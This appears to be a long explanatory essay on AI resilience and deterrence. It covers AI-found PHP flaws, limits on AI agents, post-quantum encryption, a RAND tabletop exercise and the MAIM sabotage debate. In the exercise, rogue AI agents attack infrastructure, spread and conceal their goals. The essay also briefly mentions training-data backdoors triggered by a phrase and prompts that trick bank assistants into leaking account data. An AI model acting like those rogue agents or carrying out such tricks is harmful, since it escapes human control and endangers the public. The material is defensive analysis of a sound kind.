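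The developer of Artex disowned its misuse and withdrew the code on 8 October, a day after the security company CrowdStrike reported attacks that used it. Archived copies, translations and renamed versions kept circulating. A government could still punish someone for publishing a dangerous tool or model, which might make the next publisher more careful. But the government would have to intervene before publication to keep a particular capability away from attackers.

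## How can a society that depends on AI protect itself?

If controls on AI suppliers gain defenders only a few months, much depends on how the likely victims use that time. They include hospitals, power companies, banks and ordinary offices, many of which now use AI themselves. AI is in so many organisations that a government cannot fence it off and guard it as it would a missile silo.

A hospital, for example, has to keep out attackers who use AI, perhaps to find a weak point in its website. It also has to cope if its own AI fails or somebody tampers with it. If a model that summarises patients' records starts leaving out drug allergies after an update, a firewall won't help, because nobody has broken in. The two problems overlap when the hospital gives an AI agent wide access to its computers, because an attacker who takes control of the agent gets that access too.

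In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research institute RAND, Jackson (2026) points out that most protective measures help whether the threat is a foreign state, a criminal or an AI agent acting on its own.

### Finding flaws first

Defenders as well as attackers can use AI to find weaknesses. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter from August 2026, argues that defenders have limited time to fix flaws that have built up over years. An emergency that October showed how hard this can be.

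About 70 per cent of websites use the programming language PHP. In August researchers at the security company Calif found two flaws in it that could let an outsider take over a web server. They used an AI model, but a person decided where to look, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) explains that when PHP ran out of memory, it dropped whatever it was doing and jumped to a clean-up routine, which treated half-built data as complete. A carefully written request could exploit that data to run an attacker's commands.

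*AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (Richter, 2026) reports that the researchers worked with PHP's maintainers on a fix planned for 22 October. The maintainers rushed it out on 21 October after the details leaked. Amazon had already recorded an attempted attack on one of its decoy servers on 17 October. Britain's NCSC advised anyone who couldn't install the fix to take their systems offline. London's Metropolitan Police took down its website, and Australia's cyber security agency took down its own, which carried the agency's advice on the flaws.

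Well-run companies patched their servers quickly. The hosting company Webglobe, which has 1,200 servers, updated the supported versions of PHP in about three hours, according to Lupa.cz's *PHP2Shell očima CTO Webglobe*. That evening it updated most of the older versions with an outside programmer's fixes. It had to write its own fixes for the oldest versions, and that work continued through the next day. Many website owners had no such help, and 73 per cent of PHP installations were running versions their maintainers no longer supported.

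The damage so far looks small. The internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempted attacks by that night, but such counts can be misleading. Most of the thousands of suspicious requests that Webglobe received came from tools that people were using to check whether servers were vulnerable. Three weeks later ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins. The most serious involved 24 firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, according to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*. Firewalls filter network traffic, and few people would have thought to check whether theirs contained PHP.

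Defenders were partly lucky, because an attacker had to adapt the attack to each server's exact set-up. In Hacktron's tests, the leading AI models did this in hours, while the open models failed. Hacktron expects that gap to narrow.

Secrecy may also give defenders less time in future. Researchers commonly allow 90 days for a fix before they publish a flaw, but Lupa.cz reports that three teams found the PHP flaws independently within about five weeks. If other teams found such a flaw at random times, at an average rate of one team every five weeks, the chance that none would find it within 90 days would be about 8 per cent.

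Acting on the problem was harder than finding it. PHP's maintainers had known about it for two years without treating it as urgent. The foundation responsible for PHP has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. If AI reports flaws faster than such a small team can fix them, it may add to the team's backlog without making anyone safer.

### Proving that a flaw is absent

Programmers can fix many flaws in a program and still not know whether any are left. Formal verification can rule out some kinds of flaw. It uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a program behaves as specified on every input the proof covers, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs somebody tried.

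Proving that software meets its specification has traditionally taken experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI models that write the proofs could make verification practical for far more software.

Each proof covers only what its authors specified. For example, a proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size does not cover longer inputs. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, warns that such proofs depend heavily on how people word the theorem, and that human experts often have to check the wording.

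The PHP flaws were memory errors, which such proofs can rule out, but the errors occurred only when memory ran out. A proof that assumed there would always be enough memory could have been valid and still missed them.

Formal verification needs an exact description of what the software should do. Nobody can write one for a model that is supposed to give sensible medical advice, so a hospital that uses such a model has to limit the harm it can do when it is wrong.

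### Limits and fallbacks

Jackson recommends giving an AI agent only the access it needs, for only as long as it needs it, and requiring human approval for important steps. A company can also limit how fast the agent acts. If an agent that should order one part tries to order thousands, a cap on orders per hour gives somebody time to notice. The company can give each agent its own identity, record the agent's actions under it, and be able to switch off one agent without stopping the rest.

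These limits also help against poisoned training data. Someone who slips material into a model's training data may be able to make the model misbehave only in rare circumstances, such as when a particular phrase appears, and testers may never try that phrase. But an agent without access to the company's bank account can't empty it, even if its training data was poisoned.

Companies are adopting agents faster than they are learning to control them. Jackson cites a 2026 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte of companies already using AI, in which almost a quarter made at least moderate use of agents, but only one in five of all those surveyed had a mature system for governing them. In December 2025, America's National Security Agency and its partners issued guidance on using AI safely in power stations and factories, where a mistake can cause physical damage.

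A fallback is another way to do the job when the AI fails. Nurses might keep paper charts, or engineers might run part of the power grid by hand. Jackson worries that organisations will redesign their work until it cannot continue without AI. Keeping the old method costs money even when nobody uses it, and manual controls are not much use if everyone who knew how to operate them has retired.

### One flaw in many places

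In a common-mode failure, a single cause disables many things at once, sometimes including the backups. AI is especially prone to this because many organisations use copies of the same few models. A phrase that tricks one bank's assistant into revealing account details will probably work at every bank that uses the same model. A supplier's faulty update can reach all its customers on the same day.

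A software failure in 2024 showed how expensive this can be. The security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed Windows computers and stopped them from restarting, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Jackson cites estimates that put the losses at more than $5 billion for American companies and about $13 billion worldwide.

Suppose a hospital has an AI system and a backup, and each fails on one day in 100. If the failures are independent, both systems fail on the same day about once in 27 years. If both use the same model and always fail together, it happens three or four times a year. Buying the backup from another supplier helps, but the two models may have learned from similar data or run in the same data centre. If even a tenth of each system's failures have a shared cause, the hospital loses both about every two and a half years.

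Using several suppliers gives the hospital more software to update and attackers more possible ways to get in. For most offices, a simple fallback that doesn't use AI may be a better investment than a second AI system.

### Replacing the internet's encryption

Encryption is exposed to common-mode failure too, because most of the internet relies on the same few mathematical methods. In a joint statement that OpenAI published on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had separately found weaknesses in some of these methods while testing unreleased models. They told the American government first and are keeping the details secret. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public.

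The companies advise moving faster to "post-quantum" encryption, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. It uses different mathematics, and the new findings do not affect the American standards for it. Both companies plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. Defenders were fortunate that governments had been preparing for a different threat, quantum computers, so replacements already existed.

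The NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse said that 70 per cent of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. He was more concerned about the internal networks of large organisations. In LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*, he compared the task to preparing for the millennium bug, which required programmers to update systems around the world before 2000. Railways and airports are reportedly among the most exposed.

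Owners may have to replace some equipment to make the switch. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists components that may be impossible to update after purchase. In the meantime, the NSA wants owners to isolate and monitor systems they can't fix promptly, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

Britain's timetable is much longer than the companies'. ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* gives 2031 as the target for the most important systems and 2035 for everything else. Spies are already copying encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Suppose that in 2034 a spy copies a medical record that must stay secret for 20 years. The patient is at risk if anyone breaks the old encryption before 2054, even if the hospital finishes upgrading in 2035.

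The new methods may also have weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that Claude had helped find a much better attack on HAWK, a post-quantum scheme for digital signatures. In November Anthropic described a theoretical attack on two of the new American standards, but it would need far more computing than any realistic machine could do. Experts therefore recommend building systems whose encryption is easy to replace. They also suggest considering combinations of methods based on different mathematics, so that one discovery doesn't defeat them all.

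Companies may be wrong to keep looking for such weaknesses, since somebody might steal what they find. The NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies reply that stopping would not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. That is a good reason to continue if the companies can keep the results safe.

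### Detecting trouble and recovering

Installing a fix does not remove an intruder who is already inside. After the PHP emergency, Amazon advised organisations investigating possible break-ins to check their records back to at least 17 October, according to Mynavi News' *PHP2Shellの緊急修正だけでは不十分、稼働環境の検証と侵害調査が必要* (2026). Those that found an intrusion also had to replace passwords and other credentials the intruder might have copied. Many had trouble telling whether they had installed the fix properly, because version numbers were unreliable and outside scans produced both false positives and false negatives.

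AI failures can be harder to notice, since a wrong answer may look just like a right one. The hospital could have a pharmacist compare a few of the model's summaries with the full records each day. Jackson suggests monitoring agents for behaviour that doesn't fit their jobs and setting up a public reporting line modelled on the one Americans use to report suspected terrorism. He admits that tips to the terrorism line were not always accurate or useful.

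Recovery may also require unfamiliar skills. After a storm, a power company sends crews to clear trees and repair lines, but if an AI system has made the grid unstable, engineers have to find that system, shut it down and remove its errors from the company's records. Emergency workers can usually cut the power to a burning building, but Jackson warns that they may not have clear authority to disconnect a data centre.

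### Rehearsing an attack by rogue AI

RAND tested how American officials might handle a much larger emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and most of the rest were policy analysts. They played the president's senior security advisers in two-hour sessions.

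The exercise opened with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, the participants learned that AI agents acting on their own had caused it. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and they did not communicate or reveal their goals.

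Participants could not choose a response until they knew who had attacked. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for a possible conflict over Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before it spread. They could hardly do both, but they agreed on some steps that made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of essential services and isolating data centres that the attacker might control.

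They also lacked a way to shut down only the dangerous machines and did not know which systems to disconnect first. Once they knew they were facing a rogue AI, they wanted to attack it but were not sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. In one session, participants realised that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and internet networks they would need to organise a response.

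For a future crisis, they wanted experts who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI system, probably with help from AI companies. They asked for secure communications, backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a communication channel with China set up in advance. They also wanted a plan for shutting down selected machines, perhaps with physical switches. These switches would need careful protection, since an attacker who took control of them could cause the shutdown that officials were trying to avoid.

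The exercises are better evidence of what officials lack than of what would work. Because the scenario assumed that the AI had already spread around the world, the exercises could not test whether earlier precautions would have stopped it. Smith and colleagues proposed running the scenario again with some of the requested capabilities available.

### Competing on what is left after the accidents

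Jackson thinks smaller AI accidents will be a regular part of life. He draws on Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*, which argues that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Their failures combine in ways the designers didn't foresee, such as one fault starting a fire while another silences the alarm. Their parts are also so tightly connected that trouble spreads before anybody understands it. AI agents act quickly and link systems that used to be separate, so they could make both problems worse. Extra safety devices can add complexity, which is a reason to prefer simple protections.

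Jackson concludes that countries should compete on net benefit, meaning their gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that develops advanced AI first may fall behind one that adopts it later but handles the risks better. The American and Chinese AI strategies include measures to reduce risk, but he finds that neither strategy treats these measures as a source of national advantage.

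He describes four possible futures. In the first, accidents are mostly small and local, and AI brings a large net benefit. In the second, accidents are frequent or serious enough to cancel most of the benefit. In the third, damage often spreads between companies and countries, and the total harm slightly outweighs the benefit. In the fourth, the harm far outweighs the benefit but does not destroy civilisation.

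Jackson illustrates the middle two with a hypothetical country that adopts AI later than the leader but has 5 per cent lower costs. The table extends the example to all four with invented numbers. In it, each country gains 100 a year from AI, and the follower starts two years late.

| Future | Leader's yearly costs | Leader's yearly net benefit | Follower's yearly net benefit | When the follower's total overtakes the leader's |
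|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large net benefit | 20 | 80 | 81 | After 162 years |
| Small net benefit | 90 | 10 | 14.5 | After about 6.4 years |
| Small net cost | 102 | −2 | 3.1 | Ahead from the start |
| Large net cost | 150 | −50 | −42.5 | Ahead from the start, but both lose |

Resilience matters most to the race when the harm from AI accidents is close in size to the gains from AI. In the first future, being slightly better at avoiding accidents hardly matters compared with a two-year lead. Jackson thinks that future is probably the best case, since most AI accidents so far have done fairly little damage, mainly to whoever caused them.

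The calculation also assumes that the follower eventually gets the same benefits as the leader, and that the leader's accidents don't harm the follower while it waits. If the leader could use its head start to keep everyone else behind, smaller losses from accidents would not help the follower catch up.

### Where resilience falls short

Many organisations have too little reason to pay for protection. Suppose a company could spend $1 million on a backup that would prevent a failure with a 10 per cent chance of happening. The failure would cost the company $5 million and its customers and neighbours another $20 million. The company would expect to save only $500,000, so it wouldn't buy the backup, even though society would expect to save $2.5 million. Making the company liable for the harm to others would change its decision, if it could afford to pay the compensation.

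Careful companies may also hesitate to protect themselves if they could still be harmed through less secure partners. Jackson recalls that researchers warned of this after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and suggested that businesses form coalitions to improve their defences together. That may work for large banks, but it is harder to imagine for the owners of millions of neglected websites.

Resilience can't always replace prevention, because some harm is permanent. A backup can restore a bank's customer balances, but it can't bring back a patient who died while a hospital's systems were down or make a published medical record secret again. In a pandemic, hospitals and food supplies that keep working could save many people before a vaccine is ready, but not everyone. Many participants in the RAND exercises thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI that had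 already spread widely.

Resilience might deter a government from causing a blackout for political effect if the government expects power to return within an hour. It probably does less to discourage attackers who use automated tools to try thousands of targets with little effort. After PHP's maintainers published their fix, attackers studied it to learn about the flaws, and attempts to exploit them increased. The RAND participants asked separately for ways to deter foreign governments from taking advantage of the crisis.

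A resilient society would also give a rival little reason to stop trying to build a dominant AI. Jackson acknowledges that countries unwilling to tolerate such a monopoly might try to deny the leader its benefits, but he leaves that possibility out of his analysis.

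## Could threats of sabotage stop a rival from building a dominant AI?

Even a country that is very good at surviving AI accidents and attacks may fear that a rival will build an AI powerful enough to dominate it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a government in that position to sabotage the rival's project before it succeeds. They describe a standoff, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which a government has less reason to seek AI dominance because it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

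### The case for MAIM

The case for MAIM depends on how much power superintelligence could give the first country to have it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate its premises in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. With superhuman AI scientists and engineers, such a country might field new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might eventually be able to disarm even a nuclear power. An American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. If the Americans lost control of it, Russia would still be in danger, and so would America's allies.

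Rivals would therefore have a strong motive for sabotage, and Hendrycks and Khoja think they also have the means. The data centres that train frontier models contain billions of dollars of hardware and are hard to put underground because they are so large and give off so much heat. Most AI companies have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

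Hendrycks and colleagues describe MAIM as the default because the motive and means for sabotage already exist, so governments can find themselves in it without signing a treaty. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, found it unclear whether MAIM was a forecast or a recommendation. It is both, because Hendrycks and colleagues predict that rivals will sabotage a bid for dominance and want governments to make the resulting standoff as stable as possible.

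A government that wanted to stop a rival would climb an escalation ladder, an ordered list of responses from mild to severe. It would begin with espionage, to learn what the rival was building, then move to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres. At the top are wider hostilities, in which the government threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI. Climbing slowly gives the rival chances to back down, and a mild step may be enough.

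Hendrycks and colleagues propose several ways to keep sabotage from escalating. Governments should explain the escalation ladder to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a war. They should build the largest data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Inspections and other transparency measures would help rivals tell a bid for dominance from a data centre that serves ordinary customers. Governments should also agree not to harden their AI projects against attack, much as the ABM Treaty kept the United States and the Soviet Union from building large missile defences.

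Hendrycks and Khoja also see MAIM as a route to formal agreements. A wary government is unlikely to halt its own AI project unless it can detect and stop cheating by the other side, and the ability to sabotage the other side's project would let it stop the cheating.

### Intelligence recursion

Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems would carry out AI research entirely by themselves, with each generation of AI designing the next. At present, people direct the research and use AI to help.

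A recursion could turn a small lead into a very large one. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China and a recursion makes its research ten times faster. By the time China starts its own recursion, the United States will have made another five years' worth of progress at the old pace. The gain would be smaller if the AI researchers had to wait for chips or slow experiments, but other governments could not count on that. People would also be less likely to notice mistakes, so a recursion is one of the more likely ways for a developer to lose control of its AI.

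### How MAIM differs from MAD

Under mutual assured destruction, a government threatens to retaliate after an attack. MAIM, despite its similar name, is a threat to act earlier, before a rival has finished building its AI. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States both have them.

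MAD also succeeds only if nobody uses the weapons, while MAIM would probably involve frequent spying and minor sabotage. That would make it more like the persistent engagement that American hackers already practise than like nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is a single event, but with AI, governments would have to decide how capable a project could become before they attacked it.

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make MAD work, and they doubt that MAIM meets them. The table shows their doubts beside the answers in Hendrycks and Khoja's essay.

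| What makes MAD work | Wildeford and Delaney on MAIM | Hendrycks and Khoja |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear launch is a clear red line | AI improves gradually | A recursion is a usable red line, and ambiguity can also deter |
| Governments can see missiles coming | Developers may hide a project, and outsiders may misjudge it | Inspections and other transparency measures would help |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI could disguise the attacker | The risk of sabotage deters even if nobody can identify the saboteur |
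| Enough weapons survive to retaliate | Unclear | MAIM does not depend on retaliation |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Sabotage may fail | Data centres, companies and supply chains are vulnerable |
| Nuclear weapons do not launch themselves | People may lose control of AI | This danger gives rivals another reason to intervene |
| Both sides understand the situation | Few governments think this way yet | Norms will change as officials recognise the danger |

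Hendrycks and Khoja object to judging MAIM by the standards of MAD, and they have a point about attribution. Sabotage that makes a project fail is a form of denial, which works whether or not the target knows who is responsible. But they also want to use early sabotage to signal to a rival that it has crossed a line, and an attack that is anonymous or looks like an ordinary fault cannot convey a demand.

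Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. MAD was stable because neither side could win by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of a first strike. The comparison with the ABM Treaty has a related weakness. The treaty left cities exposed, and a city cannot attack anyone. A data centre close to producing superintelligence is more like a missile that an enemy could destroy on the ground, which gives its owner a reason to use it before it is destroyed.

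### Can sabotage do enough damage?

Within days of the proposal's publication, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) questioned whether the threat was believable in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr's later essay restates their objection that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

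Hendrycks and Khoja answer the point about numbers only indirectly, by saying that data centres, companies and supply chains are all vulnerable, and that protecting them would take so much time and effort that the developer would fall behind. This is a better answer if the saboteur has a limited aim. To interrupt one project at a critical moment, the saboteur would need to disable only the data centres the project was using, and there may be few of those. Keeping the project from restarting elsewhere would take much more.

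David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks sabotage would do little more than cause delay. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that developers closely monitor a model's training and can return to a saved version if something goes wrong. Even the Stuxnet worm probably affected only about 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. AI hardware is more varied and belongs to several companies, so somebody would probably notice and stop an attack before it spread to most of the machines.

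Abecassis has also seen sabotage in tabletop exercises, where players act as governments. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. This slowed both projects, but he had not yet seen it halt AI development altogether. The exercises are weak evidence because their outcomes depend on the rules and the players' assumptions, but the results fit what he says about real projects.

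A delay could still be valuable if researchers used the time to make AI safer, but it would not necessarily help the country that is behind. Suppose the leader needs 24 months to finish and its rival needs 30. If each loses a third of its progress to the other's sabotage, the leader finishes after 36 months and the rival after 45, so the leader's advantage grows from six months to nine. To catch up, the rival would have to slow the leader by a larger proportion than the leader slows it.

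A government able to do enough damage to a rival's AI project might still hold back for fear of retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear policy of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so the United States might deter China from carrying out its threat of sabotage. Physical attacks would be riskier still. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, observes that China apparently could not launch long-range missiles at the United States in a way that Americans would recognise as non-nuclear. China may therefore have no option between a cyberattack and what looks like a nuclear attack.

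Hendrycks and Khoja think governments will become more willing to sabotage a rival's AI project. Intelligence agencies and military hackers already spy on rivals and prepare attacks. If leaders come to see a bid for superintelligence as a threat to their country's survival, they will regard sabotage as self-defence. Hendrycks and Khoja add that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

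A rival can therefore easily believe a threat to take the mild steps, but these may not achieve much, and the severe steps that could achieve more are hard to threaten credibly. Schelling's analogy of a rocking boat suggests a way around this. Even mild sabotage makes war slightly more likely, and a rival might give in because it fears that war, though the saboteur runs the same risk.

### What the target has to lose

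Threats of sabotage may not change what either side does, even if both believe the sabotage will happen. Rehman and colleagues point out that a country loses its AI project if it gives it up, and may lose the same project to sabotage if it refuses. It might as well keep going and hope the project survives.

The deterrence condition, s × G < C + a × c × P, shows how serious this is. If dominance is worth 100 to the country and continuing the project costs another 5, rivals that threaten only sabotage have to push the project's chance of success below 5 per cent to deter the country, as in the earlier example of denial without punishment. MIRI's essay similarly argues that delay alone is unlikely to deter a government that believes it could win world dominance or lose everything.

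Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. A country determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protection, which would leave less for research. The country might choose less dangerous methods if rivals made clear that they would respond most severely to a recursion. If it ignored every warning and refused to negotiate, rivals would have good evidence of its intentions and could consider "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe that a government expecting all this would go ahead.

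Their point about the cost of protection is sound. If protection raises the cost of continuing from 5 to 20, sabotage only has to reduce the chance of success to 20 per cent. The "next steps" matter more. If continuing also carries a 30 per cent chance of a punishment that would cost the country 200, its expected loss rises to 20 + (0.3 × 200) = 80. It should then stop even with a 50 per cent chance of success, which is worth only 50. But that punishment would probably mean wider hostilities. MIRI warns in its essay that MAIM would then rest on punishment rather than denial, with a much greater danger of uncontrolled escalation. Rehman and colleagues are right about sabotage alone, and this answer to their objection depends on threatening war.

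A country's promise to limit its own AI projects could achieve some of what a threat of sabotage would, and more easily, because a rival that stopped alone could lose a great deal. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to sabotage American projects, it would probably also accept limits on its own in return for an American slowdown. He expects that the United States would escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead itself.

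### Where the red line would go

Abecassis considers the lack of a usable red line the main flaw in MAIM. A good red line should be one that a country has to cross before it can commit the forbidden act, and governments must be able to monitor it and explain it clearly. He thinks a recursion comes too late to be a useful red line, since by then the developer would have almost everything it needed. If a recursion could reach superintelligence in days or weeks, as some people think, a government that needed a month to discover it and another to decide on a response would have no time to act.

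Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a recursion taking months to years. If it were faster, governments could agree on earlier lines and enforce them with inspections.

A recursion may also have no clear starting date. A company could automate a little more of its research each month, with no single step big enough to justify an attack. Strategists call this salami slicing. Drawing the line at an earlier level of skill is also difficult, because a model that gets better at ordinary programming usually gets better at AI research too. Even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can keep improving it after its main training.

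Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage would help governments obtain inspections. Abecassis finds this argument circular too, because without inspections a government may not know when to carry out the threat, and so may not be able to make it convincing. To escape the circle, the government might have to threaten things other than the suspicious project, which its rival would have good reason to resist as blackmail. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) disputes that governments could observe enough even with a better plan.

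Hendrycks and Khoja think a threat can deter without an exact red line. American generals have never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Courts apply vague standards such as "reasonable" every day. Delaney adds that Russia doesn't know exactly what would get one of its aircraft shot down near a NATO country, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would.

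These examples show that vague threats can work, but they have advantages that MAIM lacks. Both sides would notice a national blackout or an aircraft over a border, and a judge settles disagreements about what is reasonable. MAIM is also largely a case of compellence, so a government with several AI projects under way would need to know what to stop doing.

MIRI's essay suggests restricting the manufacture of advanced chips or the amount of compute in one place. Rivals could monitor these more easily and would have more time to respond. But the restrictions would delay many useful kinds of AI, and governments might have to accept the restrictions long before they were convinced of the danger.

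### A hair trigger

Rehman and colleagues worried most that MAIM would make governments nearly paranoid about each other, since none could be sure when a rival's AI had become dangerous. A government might then attack by mistake. Rehman's group feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", a phrase that Mazarr quotes in his later essay.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree with their critics about the danger but disagree about its cause. They argue that any race to superintelligence would make governments fear sudden breakthroughs they can't see. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of stealing the best models or disrupting their development. Clear escalation ladders and regular talks, they argue, would make mistakes less likely than in an unregulated race.

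That is a fair reply about the measures they recommend, but the threat of sabotage itself gives a country a reason to hurry and to hide its work. Mazarr notes that a country that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could then prevent the attack. Both the hurry and the secrecy would frighten rivals more. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to promise openness and leave their projects exposed, but those promises would be hardest to keep when a government thought it was close to winning.

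The risk of a war started by mistake depends on how long the standoff lasts. If the chance of a mistaken attack starting a war were 3 per cent a year, the total chance would be about 9 per cent over three years and 26 per cent over ten. Hendrycks and Khoja intend MAIM to hold for "some years", until governments can replace it with something they can verify better. If the replacement never came, even a small yearly risk would add up to a large one.

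### Would the first superintelligence take everything?

All of this assumes that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the rest. If it couldn't, rivals would have much less reason to risk a war over it. Wildeford and Delaney noted in 2025 that China was only about six months behind the United States, and that AI was improving steadily rather than in sudden jumps. China might also keep up by stealing American models. Like Fearon, Wildeford and Delaney expect that nuclear powers could protect enough of their weapons to retaliate.

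Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. An AI might soon be superb at writing software, for example, while new drugs still had to be tested and new weapons still had to be built. No single moment would then give one country complete dominance. In early 2026 he saw little sign that American or Chinese officials expected such a moment.

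Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could break the steady pattern, and that governments can't base their security on the hope that it won't. A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article adds that stealing a model could count as a maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft would be far less likely to start a war than a missile strike, but it would leave two countries with a dangerous model instead of one.

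If Mazarr is right, sabotage is mostly unnecessary, but governments that don't believe him might still attempt it. It would be best to persuade them in advance, because his argument would be less reassuring to a government that had just watched its rival's AI improve more in a month than in the previous year.

### A one-in-four chance?

Delaney breaks the forecast into three steps and estimates the chance of each, assuming that the earlier ones have happened. He takes the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur.

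He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. China has good spies and will probably see a recursion coming, but many influential people there doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. He then gives a 60 per cent chance that China will respond with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months. He thinks such sabotage would make strategic sense, but Chinese leaders might find it hard to begin. Finally, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. American voters care more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating China, though hawks might refuse to look weak.

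Multiplying the three inputs gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about one in four. Modest changes to the inputs make a large difference to the result.

| Assumption | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delaney's estimates | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |
| Each 10 points lower | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 15% |
| Each 10 points higher | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 | 39% |
| Each 20 points lower | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 | 8% |
| Each 20 points higher | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 58% |
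| First two steps only | 0.7 × 0.6 | 42% |

Delaney's estimates imply a 42 per cent chance that these dynamics will slow AI development by at least six months, because that delay is already part of his second step. He gives the chance as 25 per cent, but that is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also gives way.

His second step also leaves out the best outcome for MAIM. If the United States held back because it expected sabotage, China would never have to carry it out. Deterrence would have worked, but the calculation would count this as a failure because there was no attack. Delaney mentions that the United States might choose not to race for this reason, but he doesn't give that possibility a separate probability.

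He treats the steps as largely independent, although he says that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. This matters if his last 60 per cent is the general chance that the United States would back down, rather than the chance that it would back down after a Chinese attack. Suppose China would attack 80 per cent of the time if the United States was going to back down, and 30 per cent of the time if it wasn't. The overall chance of an attack is still (0.6 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 0.3) = 0.6, but the United States would back down after 0.48 / 0.6, or 80 per cent, of attacks. The final figure becomes 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 34 per cent.

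China might also sabotage American AI even if it did not expect to lose nearly all its power, for example during a war over Taiwan. Most of these corrections raise the chance of a delay, but his three inputs are still one person's judgment about events with no close precedent. The estimate is more useful for identifying where people disagree than for predicting what will happen.

### Sabotage and racing as games

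Root (2026) uses game theory to examine the same choices in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for RAND. The paper starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which each country chooses only once. In a prisoner's dilemma, two parties would do better if both cooperated than if neither did, but each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. In Root's model, the economy grows most if the two countries cooperate, but the stable outcome is that they sabotage each other.

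Invented numbers show why. The table gives the first country's payoff, and the game looks the same to its rival.

| | Rival holds back | Rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| First country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| First country sabotages | 4 | 1 |

If the rival holds back, the first country gets 4 by sabotaging and 3 by holding back. If the rival sabotages, the first country gets 1 by sabotaging and 0 by holding back. Sabotage is better either way, so both countries choose it and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

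In the usual textbook account, playing the game repeatedly can solve this problem, because each side can punish the other in the next round. A country that sabotages a cooperative rival gains an extra 1 today but then gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round. Let d be how much it values each round compared with the one before. Holding back is worthwhile if the later losses, worth 2d / (1 − d) today, are at least 1. This requires d to be at least one third, and most governments care about the future that much.

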